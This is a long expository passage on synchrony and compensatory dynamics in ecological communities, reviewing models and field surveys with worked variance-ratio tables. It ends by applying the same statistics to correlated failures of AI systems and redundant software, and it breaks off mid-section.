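The reason for the cancellation can be seen in the model that Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, use to extend this work. A species' growth in a given year depends on three things:

- crowding, which counts the species' own members in full and each member of a competitor at some fraction, the competition coefficient;
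- the environment, which may favour the species that year or harm it;
- demographic stochasticity.

Suppose the two species differ only in how they respond to the environment, and a bad year leaves both one unit below their average. Both are then less crowded and grow back. Now suppose instead that the year leaves A one unit above its average and P one unit below. A's surplus slows A's growth, but P's shortfall speeds it up. If the competition coefficient is close to 1, these effects nearly cancel, so A barely declines and P barely recovers. The gap between them persists into the next year, when the environment may widen it further.

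Competition thus lets opposed swings build up, and since these cancel in the total, the total doesn't change. The next table applies the model to A and P, ignoring demographic stochasticity. Each year the environment gives the two species a shared push with a standard deviation of 2 and an opposed push with a standard deviation of 1. Both species average 10, and the community recovers from a shared push within a year. (The calculation assumes small fluctuations, as Loreau and de Mazancourt do.)

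| Competition coefficient | Each species' average if the other were absent | Share of a gap left after a year | Variance of each species | Covariance | VR | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 5 | 3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 67% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 89% | 8.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 95% | 13.8 | −5.8 | 0.6 | 16 |

The first row is the pair from the earlier example. With a coefficient of 0.5, competition is far from weak, because each species would be 50% more abundant without the other. Yet the covariance is still clearly positive, and it turns negative only when the coefficient passes about 0.76. The variance of the total stays at 16 throughout, because competition raises the summed variances by as much as it lowers the summed covariances.

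For any number of species of this kind, Loreau and de Mazancourt obtain

CV(total)² = (φₑ σₑ² + σ_d² / N) / (r(2 − r)),

where φₑ is the synchrony index φ applied to the species' responses to the environment instead of their abundances, σₑ² is the variance of those responses, σ_d² is the strength of demographic stochasticity, N is the average total and r is the species' maximum growth rate. The competition coefficient does not appear. In the example φₑ is 0.8, σₑ² is 0.05 and r is 1, which gives a CV of 0.2, the same as the total's standard deviation of 4 divided by its mean of 20.

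Competition can still affect variability through N. Stronger competition lowers the average total, and chance births and deaths affect a smaller community more, so the total becomes somewhat more variable relative to its mean. Loreau and de Mazancourt therefore regard competition as generally destabilizing, contrary to the idea that it stabilizes communities through compensation.

The exact cancellation requires species that are alike in everything except their responses. Loreau and de Mazancourt cite theoretical work in which unequal competition strongly destabilizes both the species and the total, and other work in which differences in growth rate can steady the total. They also found that stronger competition makes species less variable when growth is fast, competition is weak and there are few species. So the result is better read as a reason not to expect competition to steady the total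 than as a law. It fits the experiments of Gross and colleagues, where growing together made species less synchronous but, in grassland, more variable.

### What to expect if all species are equivalent

The usual baseline for the covariances is independence, a VR of 1. In 2008 Loreau and de Mazancourt proposed a different one. Gonzalez and Loreau describe the model, which generalizes Hubbell's neutral theory by letting the size of the community vary. It can be built up in steps:

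1. Every individual has the same chances of giving birth and dying, whatever its species.
2. Chance decides which individuals leave descendants, so each species' share of the community drifts. The shares must add up to 100%, so if one rises, others have to fall.
3. The total also fluctuates. It shrinks when crowded, grows when there is room, and rises and falls with the environment, which affects all individuals alike.
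4. A species' abundance is its share multiplied by the total.

The second step makes changes in relative abundance negatively correlated, and the third moves all the absolute abundances in the same direction. If the total varies enough, the absolute abundances covary positively. Hubbell's version has a fixed total and omits the third step, so it predicts negative covariance in both relative and absolute abundances.

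A's share of the total count is 54%, 46%, 56% and 44%. P's share is the remainder, so the shares are perfectly negatively correlated, even though the abundances have a correlation of 0.6.

How much a community's total abundance must vary for the covariance to be positive depends on the size of the community. For two equally common species, the total's CV must be more than about twice the standard deviation of a species' share. Suppose the shares change only by chance and every individual is replaced once a year. In a community of 10,000 individuals, the standard deviation of a share over thirty years would typically be about one percentage point, so a total that varies by 3% is enough for positive covariance. In a community of 100, the standard deviation would be about eleven points, and the total would have to vary by more than 20%. Most communities that ecologists count are large and variable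 enough that we would ordinarily expect positive covariance.

This result means that positive covariance need not indicate weak competition. In a neutral community, an individual of another species competes exactly as strongly as one of the same species, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in the earlier table. The species still rise and fall together because they all respond to the environment in the same way, so there are hardly any opposing fluctuations for competition to enlarge.

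If equivalent species in a community would have a VR of 1.6, then a measured VR of 1 means that something is reducing the covariance between species, perhaps differences in how they respond to the weather. Gonzalez and Loreau write that independent fluctuations may involve compensatory dynamics, and that positive correlations alone cannot rule them out.

A neutral baseline is difficult to apply in practice because it has to be fitted to each community, with estimates of its density dependence and environmental variability. In 2009, Gonzalez and Loreau knew of nobody who had done this to measure the role of the environment in compensatory dynamics. Comparison with a neutral baseline can show that species fluctuate less alike than equivalent species would, but it cannot turn a positive sum of covariances into a negative one. Houlahan and colleagues defined compensatory dynamics by a negative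 sum, and by that definition such dynamics remain rare whichever baseline is used.

### Growth rates instead of abundances

Loreau and de Mazancourt also suggested analysing how species' per capita growth rates covary, since these are more predictable than abundances. A species' per capita growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of its abundance from one year to the next. If its abundance goes from 100 to 120, its growth rate is ln(120/100), or about 0.18.

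A species' abundance depends partly on conditions in earlier years. If a gap between two competitors takes ten years to close, this year's abundances reflect the weather of the past ten, and competition controls how much of that weather's effect remains. A growth rate mostly reflects the latest year. The difference is clear in the earlier model of A and P, where the environmental effects on the two species have a correlation of 0.6.

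| Competition coefficient | Correlation of abundances | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | −0.42 | 0.77 |

The correlation of abundances changes sign as competition gets stronger, although the environment affects the species the same way in every row. The correlation of growth rates rises a little and then levels off. For species that recover more slowly, keeping 80% of a shared disturbance from one year to the next, the correlation of growth rates would stay between 0.60 and 0.63, while the correlation of abundances would fall from 0.60 to −0.62.

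Growth rates are therefore a better guide to whether species respond alike to the environment. They are a poor guide to competition, which in this model only makes them slightly more synchronous. They also mostly miss slow offsetting of the kind found at Jasper Ridge and Kellogg, because taking differences between successive years gives a two-year cycle about ten times the weight of a ten-year cycle with the same variance. Counting errors matter more as well, because each growth rate contains the errors of two counts. And people who depend on the total amount of fodder or number of fish care about abundances rather than growth rates.

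### Removing competition and the environment from a model

Simulations and theory show that covariances can hide competition. To learn what drives real communities, researchers have followed the advice of Ranta and colleagues and modelled competition explicitly. *Environmental responses, not species interactions, determine synchrony of dominant species* (Tredennick, de Mazancourt and colleagues, 2017) reviews two earlier attempts. Mutshinda and colleagues (2009) fitted a population model to series of insect and bird abundances and separated the variation over time due to competition from that due to the environment. They found that positively correlated responses to the environment determined the dynamics. Thibaut and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion for reef fish.

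Tredennick and colleagues see three weaknesses in this approach. Neither study calculated how much synchrony would change if competition or environmental variation were absent. Both studies estimated competition from the abundances of whole populations, which may miss interactions between neighbouring individuals. Fluctuations in abundance may also hide the processes that cause them, as in the model of A and P.

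Their own data avoid the second problem. At five semiarid grasslands in Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and New Mexico, botanists had mapped every plant in permanent one-metre squares each year, for periods of 19 to 41 years in the first half of the twentieth century and shortly after. Because the maps show who grew next to whom, Tredennick and colleagues could estimate competition from whether plants with more neighbours survived less often or grew less. They fitted statistical models of survival, growth and recruitment to the two to four dominant species at each site, joined them into simulated communities, and then removed one influence at a time:

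- To remove competition, they set the effect of every species on every other to zero and kept crowding within each species.
- To remove environmental variation, they took out the differences between good and bad years.
- To remove demographic stochasticity, they used a version of the model that follows the distribution of plant sizes instead of individual plants.

Synchrony, measured as φ of the growth rates, averaged 0.62 with environmental variation and 0.43 without it. The drop was about a third in Arizona, two-fifths in Montana and New Mexico, and almost half in Kansas. Removing competition changed synchrony by at most 5% at any site, and removing demographic stochasticity raised it by 6% on average.

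Most of the remaining φ of 0.43 comes from how the index is calculated. Independent species with equal variances have a φ of 1/S, which averages 0.37 over these five sites, and unequal abundances raise it. The growth rates were therefore close to independent once the effect of the environment was removed.

In Idaho, removing environmental variation raised synchrony by 9%. Tredennick and colleagues attribute this to a sagebrush, *Artemisia tripartita*, which could not maintain itself in a constant environment and became very scarce in those simulations. When they left it out, the Idaho results were similar to those from the other sites.

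The dominant species overlapped little in what they need, so competition between them was weak to begin with, and removing it could not have had a strong effect, as Tredennick and colleagues acknowledge. They found that competition did not govern synchrony in these grasslands, but this may not hold where species compete more strongly. Their study also leaves out rare species and herbivores. "Environment" has a broad meaning here, since the year-to-year differences in the model would include the effects of a grasshopper outbreak as well as those of a drought.

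The same sites show how abundances can mislead. In Kansas, φ was 0.54 for the three species' growth rates but only 0.15 for the percentage of ground they covered. VR can never exceed φ multiplied by the number of species, so the VR of cover was at most 0.45, which indicates clear offsetting. In Idaho, it was at most about 0.7. A survey based on covariances of cover would have counted both sites as compensatory, and an ecologist might have inferred competition. Yet the data on mapped plants showed that competition was weak at both sites. Slow drift, or a long recovery from some disturbance, could account for the offsetting.

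Environmental forcing can synchronize species even if synchrony is no higher where the environment varies more. *Community Synchrony in Aquatic Macroinvertebrates Is Unrelated to Environmental Variability* (2026) reports no relationship between the two among freshwater invertebrates, and notes that earlier studies found environmental fluctuations raising synchrony in some cases and lowering it in others. Synchrony depends on how alike the species' responses are, and a more variable environment need not make them more alike. For instance, doubling both swings of A and P would leave VR at 1.6.

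### What a positive sum rules out

A positive sum of covariances rules out a fixed total, unless it results from chance or uneven counting. It can also rule out very strong competition, but only if we know how the species respond to the environment. With the environmental pushes assumed for A and P, positive covariance means that the competition coefficient is below about 0.76. If the shared push were twice as large, the limit would be about 0.94. If the two species responded identically, they would fluctuate in perfect synchrony at any coefficient below 1, and we could learn nothing about competition from positive covariance.

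Houlahan and colleagues may well have been right that shared influences drive most year-to-year change, and the studies of insects, birds, reef fish and grasses all support this. But the support comes from models that estimate competition separately, and it concerns only the fluctuations. Covariances measure how species vary together around their mean abundances, so they omit competition's effect on the means. In the table's row for a coefficient of 0.5, the two species covary positively, yet each reduces the other to two-thirds of the abundance it would have alone. The covariance would not reveal this reduction however long the record, but removing one species and counting the other would.

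## How often compensatory dynamics have been found since

The 2007 survey by Houlahan and colleagues relied on one count a year and did not compare its values with those expected by chance. *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* notes that it also left out birds. Later surveys have added birds, more frequent counts and null models. Zooplankton, birds and other vertebrates mostly rise and fall together, as the communities in the 2007 survey did. Grassland plants offset one another more often.

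### Crustaceans in 54 lakes

In *Synchronous dynamics of zooplankton competitors prevail in temperate lake ecosystems*, Vasseur, Fox and colleagues (2014) compiled counts of copepods and cladocerans from 58 sites in 54 lakes. Of these sites, 42 were in Ontario and the rest were in Wisconsin, Florida, Germany and Switzerland. The records covered an average of 17 years and 27 species. Field crews sampled often enough to reveal cycles lasting from about a month to about a decade.

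The measure was the modulus ratio. Because it falls as species are added, Vasseur and colleagues compared each value with a null model:

1. They calculated the ratio for each site at many cycle lengths, on every tenth day of the record.
2. They moved each species' fluctuations forwards or backwards by a random part of a cycle and recalculated the ratio, 1,000 times over.
3. They classed the site as synchronous at that date and cycle length if the real ratio was above the median of the 1,000 values, and as compensatory if it was below.

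The analysis covered about 1.1 million combinations of site, date and cycle length, of which 85.8% were synchronous and 14.2% compensatory. Synchrony was ubiquitous on the annual cycle. Vasseur and colleagues report that the real ratio was higher than all 1,000 randomized ones in 79% of cases.

The median is a lenient standard for compensatory dynamics, since independent species would fall below it half the time. If 28.4% of the combinations came from independent species and the rest from synchronous ones, 14.2% would still count as compensatory even though no species offset one another. A proper significance test would have needed about a million randomizations for each combination, which was more computing than Vasseur and colleagues could do. The 1.1 million combinations are also far from independent, because neighbouring dates and similar cycle lengths share most of their data, and many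 of the Ontario lakes share their weather.

Compensatory combinations did not cluster at the same cycle lengths or in the same years across regions. Vasseur and colleagues suggest that compensatory dynamics have local causes, while the influences that synchronize species act over much larger areas.

### Grasslands along a rainfall gradient

The clearest disagreement with the 2007 survey comes from grasslands. In *Biotic mechanisms of community stability shift along a precipitation gradient*, Hallett, Hsu and colleagues analysed nine North American sites with at least nine years of data each, ranging from tallgrass prairie in Kansas to the arid Southwest and the Mediterranean climate of California. They excluded data in which the percentages of ground covered had to add up to 100, because a fixed total forces the covariances to be negative.

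Tests using 10,000 sets of cyclic shifts found that the variance ratio (VR) was significantly below 1 at five of the nine sites. If species were independent at every site and each site had a 2.5% chance of a VR that low, five or more such results would occur about once in a million such surveys.

VR was lower where rainfall varied more from year to year. Rainfall variability accounted for 37% of the variation in VR between sites, but with only nine sites the evidence was marginal (p = 0.05). Total rainfall had no relation to VR, though wetter sites had more species. In a regression on eight of the sites, stability was about 1.8 higher where VR was 0.5 lower, and 0.17 higher for each additional species per square metre. The regression explained 86% of the variation in stability, but with three predictors and eight sites, it would explain a good deal even if the predictors were irrelevant.

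Hallett and colleagues suggest that where rainfall varies widely, the competitive ranking of species changes with the weather, so different species do well in different years. The offsetting seems to occur mainly among the dominant plants. In an experiment they cite from the shortgrass steppe, negative covariance was stronger where the dominant species made up more of the vegetation. Covariance was more positive where researchers had removed the dominants, because rare species increased and declined together as wet years came and went. At Jasper Ridge, the dominant species were highly asynchronous even though most species responded positively to more rain. VR mostly reflects the dominant species, so a grassland can have a low VR while most of its species fluctuate together.

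Zhao and colleagues later found that VR was below 1 in 72.7% of grassland plots, but this is not independent support because they reused six of the site records that Hallett and colleagues assembled.

*Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability* (Valencia, de Bello and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to plant communities around the world and found that synchrony mattered more for stability than the number of species did. Changes in land management, added nutrients and simulated climate change had weak and varying effects on stability, although they altered how richness, synchrony and stability interact. A strong link between synchrony and stability does not show that compensatory dynamics are common. The total's coefficient of variation is √φ times that of the average species, so less synchronous communities will tend to be steadier even if all of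 them are more synchronous than independent species would be.

### Birds, mammals and reptiles

*Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* covers 19 assemblages of breeding birds, 17 from Europe and two from North America. Observers had mapped breeding territories on plots of at least 7 hectares for 10 to 57 years. The analysis tested three abundance-based indices of association against two null models for each assemblage, for a total of 114 tests. Associations were positive in 61% of the tests, negative in 33% and indistinguishable from chance in 6%. When the same records were reduced to presence or absence, 61% of the tests gave a random result, 20% a positive one and 19% a negative one. Presence-or-absence data miss changes in the numbers of a species that breeds on the plot every year.

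These percentages count tests, and a single assemblage can contribute six. The null models for abundance also assigned territories at random to species and years, in proportion to the observed totals. This ignores that bird numbers tend to carry over from one year to the next. As with shuffling the years, it probably exaggerates the evidence in both directions, which would help explain why so few results were random.

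The researchers repeated the analysis within foraging guilds, whose members are more likely to compete, but negative associations fell to 20% of tests, while 58% were positive. Omnivores, mostly crows and their relatives, were the exception, with 83% of tests negative and none positive. Birds that feed on tree trunks were especially likely to be positively associated.

Picó and colleagues compiled the largest set of vertebrate records. They checked more than 300 studies and kept 124 communities of birds, mammals or reptiles that observers had counted annually for at least ten years. The communities had 2 to 46 recorded species, and the records averaged 22 years. For each community, they calculated φ and the abundance-weighted version of η.

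They compared these values with those of simulated communities in which correlations between species were weak (random values between −0.1 and 0.1), strongly positive (0.9 to 1), or nearly as negative as is possible in a community of that size. Most real communities had higher φ and η than the weakly correlated simulations. But the simulated records lasted 200 years, so their values varied much less by chance than those from a 22-year record would, and a single real community may exceed the benchmark through luck alone. The simulated species also all had the same average abundance, whereas real communities often have dominant species, which raise φ. Unequal abundances do not raise η in this way, so its positive values are better evidence of synchrony.

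Picó and colleagues sorted the communities by both indices. In 46.0% of them, η was positive but φ was low. Species tended to move together, but differences in the size and timing of their fluctuations still made the total steadier, especially in communities with many species. Another 37.9% had a positive η and a high φ, so their species moved together and the total was less stabilized. In total, 104 of the 124 communities had a positive η, whereas about half would if species fluctuated independently. Of the 20 with a negative η, few had the low φ expected of classic compensatory dynamics. Some instead had a high φ, and these contained only a few species, one of which dominated the total.

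The researchers then used structural equation models, which are linked regressions that let one variable affect another directly and also through a third. They fitted these to the 103 communities that had enough data on lifespan and climate. Each path in such a model has a coefficient, here the number of standard deviations by which one variable changes when the other rises by one standard deviation. Having more species went with greater stability in every version, but the route depended on the index:

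| Synchrony measure | Effect of more species on synchrony | Main route from species number to stability | Overall effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Negative | Through lower synchrony | 0.17 |
| S (VR − 1) | Positive (0.45) | Direct | 0.20 |
| η | Positive, but weak | Direct | 0.22 |

For example, the direct path from species richness (S) to stability was 0.29. More species also raised synchrony (0.45), which in turn lowered stability (−0.21), so the indirect path was 0.45 × −0.21, or −0.09. The total effect was therefore 0.20.

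The change of sign may have nothing to do with the animals, because φ can fall while VR and η rise even if the correlation between species stays the same. Picó and colleagues conclude that the indices are not interchangeable.

They also point out a possible bias in their data. Observers tend to record species that a single method can detect, and these are likely to be similar and respond alike to the weather. This would inflate synchrony most in communities with few recorded species, but synchrony prevailed at all levels of species richness.

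### Where species have offset one another

The best examples of compensatory dynamics come from settings where one influence dominates and affects species differently. Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez (2005) tested the storage effect on two diatoms under an oscillating temperature. In this theory of coexistence, each species gains in the conditions that suit it and has some way of surviving the rest, such as a dormant stage. According to Gonzalez and Loreau, temperature changes at the right frequency allowed either diatom to recover when it became rare, so both persisted.

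Other laboratory communities gave less uniform results. Gonzalez and Descamps (2004) found that irregular but autocorrelated temperature changes significantly lowered the summed covariances, compared with a constant temperature. Zhang and Zhang (2006) exposed cultures to a sudden cold spell. Some species grew to make up for the losses of others when nutrients were scarce, but not when they were plentiful, and total biomass fell in the nutrient-rich cultures. Petchey and colleagues (2002) found that a variable environment tended to lower the summed covariances, yet total biomass was less stable in more diverse communities, because the individual species fluctuated more and differed greatly in biomass. Gonzalez and Loreau note that none of these experiments used methods that separate timescales.

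Klug and colleagues (2000) enclosed lake plankton and changed the acidity of the water. Groups of algae offset one another, and so did species of large plant-eating zooplankton. VR was lowest where two groups interacted and the acid directly affected at least one of them, so neither competition nor acid alone would explain the strongest offsetting. Offsetting between diatoms and green algae coincided with higher plant production in the acidified enclosures than in the controls, but the large grazers made up for only part of their lost biomass.

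Researchers also acidified a whole Canadian lake, Lake 302S, and compared it with a neighbouring one. Gonzalez and Loreau report that VR was below 1 for algae and rotifers (microscopic animals) in the acidified lake and above 1 in the reference lake. Cladocerans, copepods and fish had fewer species and lost some of them. Their VR was about 1, and their total biomass declined. The researchers concluded that offsetting needs a group with many fast-growing species that spread easily. They tested VR by shuffling, so the difference between the lakes is stronger evidence than the significance of either value.

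Compensatory dynamics have been found in grasslands without any manipulation of the environment. Bai and colleagues (2004) analysed 24 years of plant production in Inner Mongolia and found offsetting changes among three groups of perennial plants: grasses that spread by underground stems, grasses that grow in clumps, and broad-leaved herbs. Rainfall from January to July was the main climatic cause. In 207 experimental plots in Minnesota where researchers had planted different numbers of species, negative correlations between species contributed to steadier total production (Tilman and colleagues, 2006).

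The desert rodents of Portal, Arizona, are often cited alongside these cases, but their example of compensation is a pocket mouse that colonized the plots from 1995 and made up for 66% of the excluded kangaroo rats' energy use. Gonzalez and Loreau take this as a sign that movement between places affects whether compensation happens. One replacement in thirty years cannot show whether the rodents offset each other from year to year.

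Most of these cases concern groups of similar species instead of single species. Barraquand and colleagues calculated η within and between guilds in their French coastal reserve, separately for winter and the warm season. Among 26 wader species, and among 17 waterfowl species, η was mostly positive, and every value that differed significantly from zero was positive. They also correlated the total number of waders with the total number of waterfowl. Waders prefer mudflats and waterfowl prefer deeper water, so changes in water level should affect them in opposite ways. The correlation was positive in the warm season and negative in winter, both before and after 2006, when managers lowered the water.

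The negative winter correlation was not statistically significant, but simulations showed that the test often misses real offsetting when there are only two groups. Barraquand and colleagues suggest that the reserve's 120 hectares are close to full in winter, so more waders leave room for fewer ducks. Since the birds choose where to settle, the pattern may provide little information about births and deaths. A smaller comparison was between cormorants and a group made up of grey herons and little egrets, which compete for roosts. From year to year they were synchronous or unrelated, but they offset each other on a timescale of about eight years, as the mix of species slowly changed.

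### Why experiments and surveys disagree

Experimenters choose which influence to vary and often which species to include, whereas surveys record populations exposed to many influences at once. If two diatoms with different temperature preferences are kept in a flask where only the temperature changes, one should increase as the other declines. In a lake, storms, grazers and winter would also affect both species, which could make them rise and fall together. The experiments therefore show that opposed responses can produce compensatory dynamics, and the surveys show how often other influences outweigh those responses.

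The contrast is also less sharp than the best examples suggest. In the experiments that Gross and colleagues reanalysed, growing together reduced synchrony, but on average not enough for species to offset one another. Hallett and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, both found compensatory dynamics in grasslands even under natural weather.

Vasseur and colleagues point out that yearly counts mainly separate good years from bad ones and may hide competition that decides which species win within a year. This is a reasonable objection to the 2007 survey, but it cannot explain why offsetting is rare in their own data, which resolve cycles of about a month and are still mostly synchronous. The monthly bird counts from the French reserve showed the same pattern. Records that are too short may be a greater problem for long-lived animals. Picó and colleagues note that some of their series cover a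 few generations at most. A laboratory culture of algae can pass through dozens of generations in a few weeks, which gives competitors far more opportunity to replace one another.

Summing species into groups before calculating a synchrony index can make species that fluctuate together overall appear to offset one another. Suppose ten wader species and ten waterfowl species share a reserve, and each species' abundance has a variance of 5.5. Changes in water level that favour one group and harm the other contribute 1, weather that affects all twenty species alike contributes 0.5, and the species' own independent fluctuations contribute 4. The covariance is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 between two species in the same group and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 between two species in different groups.

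| Parts of the community | Sum of the parts' variances | Variance of the total | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 species | 110 | 280 | 2.5 |
| 2 groups | 380 | 280 | 0.74 |

The total is the same in both rows, but the species are synchronous while the groups offset each other, with a correlation of −0.26. The water level makes species within a group more alike and the groups less alike, and there are enough pairs within groups for the first effect to dominate. Barraquand and colleagues found something similar in a simulation, where a stronger shared driver with opposite effects on two guilds made the whole community look less compensatory. So the mostly positive covariances that Houlahan and colleagues found between species are compatible with the offsetting that Bai and colleagues found between groups. Comparing only similar species, as the analysis of bird guilds did, tends to remove the opposed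 responses along with the irrelevant pairs.

Plot size could explain why plants differ from other organisms in the surveys. Most of the grassland sites used plots of one square metre, where neighbouring plants compete for the same soil. The bird plots covered at least 7 hectares, and lake samples represent a whole lake or basin. *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* found that positive associations became more likely as plots got larger, as expected if species compete locally but share the influence of weather. No survey has compared plants and animals on plots scaled to the area over which each competes.

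In the few communities where Picó and colleagues found negative η but high φ, a single dominant species limited the effect of offsetting. Two or more dominant species with opposite preferences can instead bring VR below 1 even though many rare species are synchronous, as seems to happen in the dry grasslands. An index that weights every species equally might well class those grasslands as synchronous.

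When Picó and colleagues removed trends from φ, their model explained 24% of the differences in stability between communities instead of 31%, mostly because synchrony had less effect. With S, the effect of synchrony on stability weakened from −0.21 to −0.13 and was no longer significant. Part of the stability of these communities therefore came from slow changes in which species were common, more like the Portal pocket mouse example than the diatoms. Trends can either hide compensatory dynamics or look like them, so detrending will raise the number of compensatory communities in some collections and lower it in others.

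Of these explanations, the choice of driver and the grouping of species have the most support, because researchers have found offsetting changes in the field where one driver has opposite effects on different groups. Yearly sampling has the least support, at least for plankton. The table shows how often the surveys found synchrony, but the figures are not directly comparable because some are percentages of communities and others are percentages of tests or of combinations of place and time.

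| Study | Organisms | Index | Share synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlahan and colleagues | Plants and animals, 41 communities | Sign of the summed covariances | 31 of 41 communities |
| Vasseur and colleagues | Crustacean zooplankton, 58 sites | Modulus ratio, against the median of a null model | 85.8% of combinations of site, date and cycle length |
| Hallett and colleagues | Grassland plants, nine sites | VR, against cyclic shifts | At most four of nine sites; VR was significantly below 1 at the other five |
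| Zhao and colleagues | Grassland plants, 150 plots at six of the same sites | VR | 27.3% of plots |
| *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* | Breeding birds, 19 assemblages | Three abundance indices, each with two null models | 61% of tests |
| Barraquand and colleagues | Wetland birds, one reserve | η and the modulus ratio | The one community was mostly synchronous |
| Picó and colleagues | Birds, mammals and reptiles, 124 communities | Abundance-weighted η | 83.9% of communities |

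## Measuring whether AI systems fail on the same tasks

People often run several AI systems at once so that one can catch another's mistakes. Three language models (programs that generate text) may answer the same legal question, with the majority answer taken, or one model may grade what another has written. This helps only if the models fail on different questions, just as a meadow's total growth holds steady in a dry year only if some grasses grow more while others shrink.

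### The failure table

A failure table has a row for each AI system and a column for each task, with a 1 where the system failed the task and a 0 where it succeeded. Schluter's presence-absence table has the same form, with species in place of systems and samples in place of tasks. In the invented example below, five systems each attempt 100 tasks. To save space, each column groups tasks with identical results.

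| | 6 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks | 74 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Systems that fail | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each system fails 10 tasks. All five fail the same 6, and the other 20 failures fall on 20 different tasks.

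The variance ratio (VR) is calculated the same way as for presences. Each system has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the five variances sum to 0.45. The number of systems that fail a task has a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of (6 × 25 + 20 × 1)/100 = 1.7, so its variance is 1.7 − 0.25 = 1.45. This gives VR = 1.45/0.45 = 3.2 and a synchrony index of φ = 1.45/(5 × 0.3)² = 0.64. Any two systems fail together on 6% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Their covariance is therefore 0.05, and their correlation is 0.05/0.09 = 0.56.

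Shuffling works better on this table than on a record of years because tasks have no natural order, so there is usually no autocorrelation to destroy. Questions about the same passage of text are an exception, since they resemble one another as neighbouring plots do. If we shuffle each system's results separately, VR averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance cannot explain a value of 3.2.

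Dividing the number of systems by VR gives the number of independent systems whose average failure rate would vary as much, here 5/3.2, or about 1.6. AI researchers already calculate this figure as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), a formula from survey sampling in which k is the number of systems and r is the average correlation between their errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula matches a variance ratio only if the systems' errors have equal variances.

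A search of preprints found none that applied the variance ratio or ecologists' null models to AI failures. Using them this way is therefore a proposal, although each part of the arithmetic has been published. The closest published borrowing from ecology is the idea of response diversity, which means that species with the same function respond differently to a disturbance.

### One ratio, two kinds of joint failure

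All five systems fail together on 6% of tasks. If their failures were independent, they would do so on 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a homogenisation ratio, which divides the observed rate at which every system fails by the rate expected under independence. The ratio is 6,000 for all five systems but only 6 for any two of them, so ratios from panels of different sizes are not comparable.

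VR cannot replace this count. Suppose instead that four of the five systems fail each of ten tasks, with each system succeeding on two of the ten, and that each system also fails two tasks that no other system fails. Each system still fails 10 tasks, and any two still fail 6 together, so every pairwise correlation, VR and φ are unchanged.

| | All five share 6 failures | Four at a time share 10 failures |
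|---|---|---|
| VR | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Tasks that all five fail | 6 | 0 |
| Tasks that most of the five fail | 6 | 10 |

A user who can recognise a right answer would prefer the second set of systems, because one of them always has it, while a user who follows the majority would prefer the first. If the systems failed independently, the majority would fail on fewer than 1% of tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the majority's shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting better ones, and some from errors that the models share.

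### Why independently written programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem in N-version programming long before language models. Separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Such a system can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions written independently do not necessarily fail independently.

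Their proof uses the share of all the programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on a given input. They called it the intensity of coincident errors. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, speaks of difficulty. For AI systems, task difficulty is the share of systems of a given kind that would fail a task. Writing θ for it, the argument runs as follows:

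1. Pick a task at random, and pick two systems independently of each other.
2. Each system fails the task with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ².
3. Over all tasks, the two fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ².
4. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so this rate exceeds the one expected under independence by the variance of θ.

The excess of joint failures disappears only if every task is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%.

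The covariance between any two systems is thus the variance of difficulty, and

VR = 1 + (S − 1) var(θ) / (p(1 − p)),

where S is the number of systems and p their average failure rate. For the coins, var(θ) is 0.01 and the correlation is 0.04. VR is 1.04 for two coins and 2.96 for fifty, although no coin affects another.

Difficulty therefore acts on AI systems as environmental forcing acts on species. A hard task makes every system more likely to fail, just as equivalent species under the same weather tend to rise and fall together. Unlike weather, difficulty cannot make systems of a single kind offset one another, because the covariance between them is the variance of difficulty across tasks, which is never negative. Different tasks may be difficult for two different kinds of system, and the covariance between them is then the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative.

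Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how these differences in difficulty affect majority voting. In one hypothetical case, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with these differences in difficulty it takes seventeen. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority vote of five raises the failure rate from 60% to 68%.

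### Two experiments with one missile program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification and without consulting one another, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on one million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

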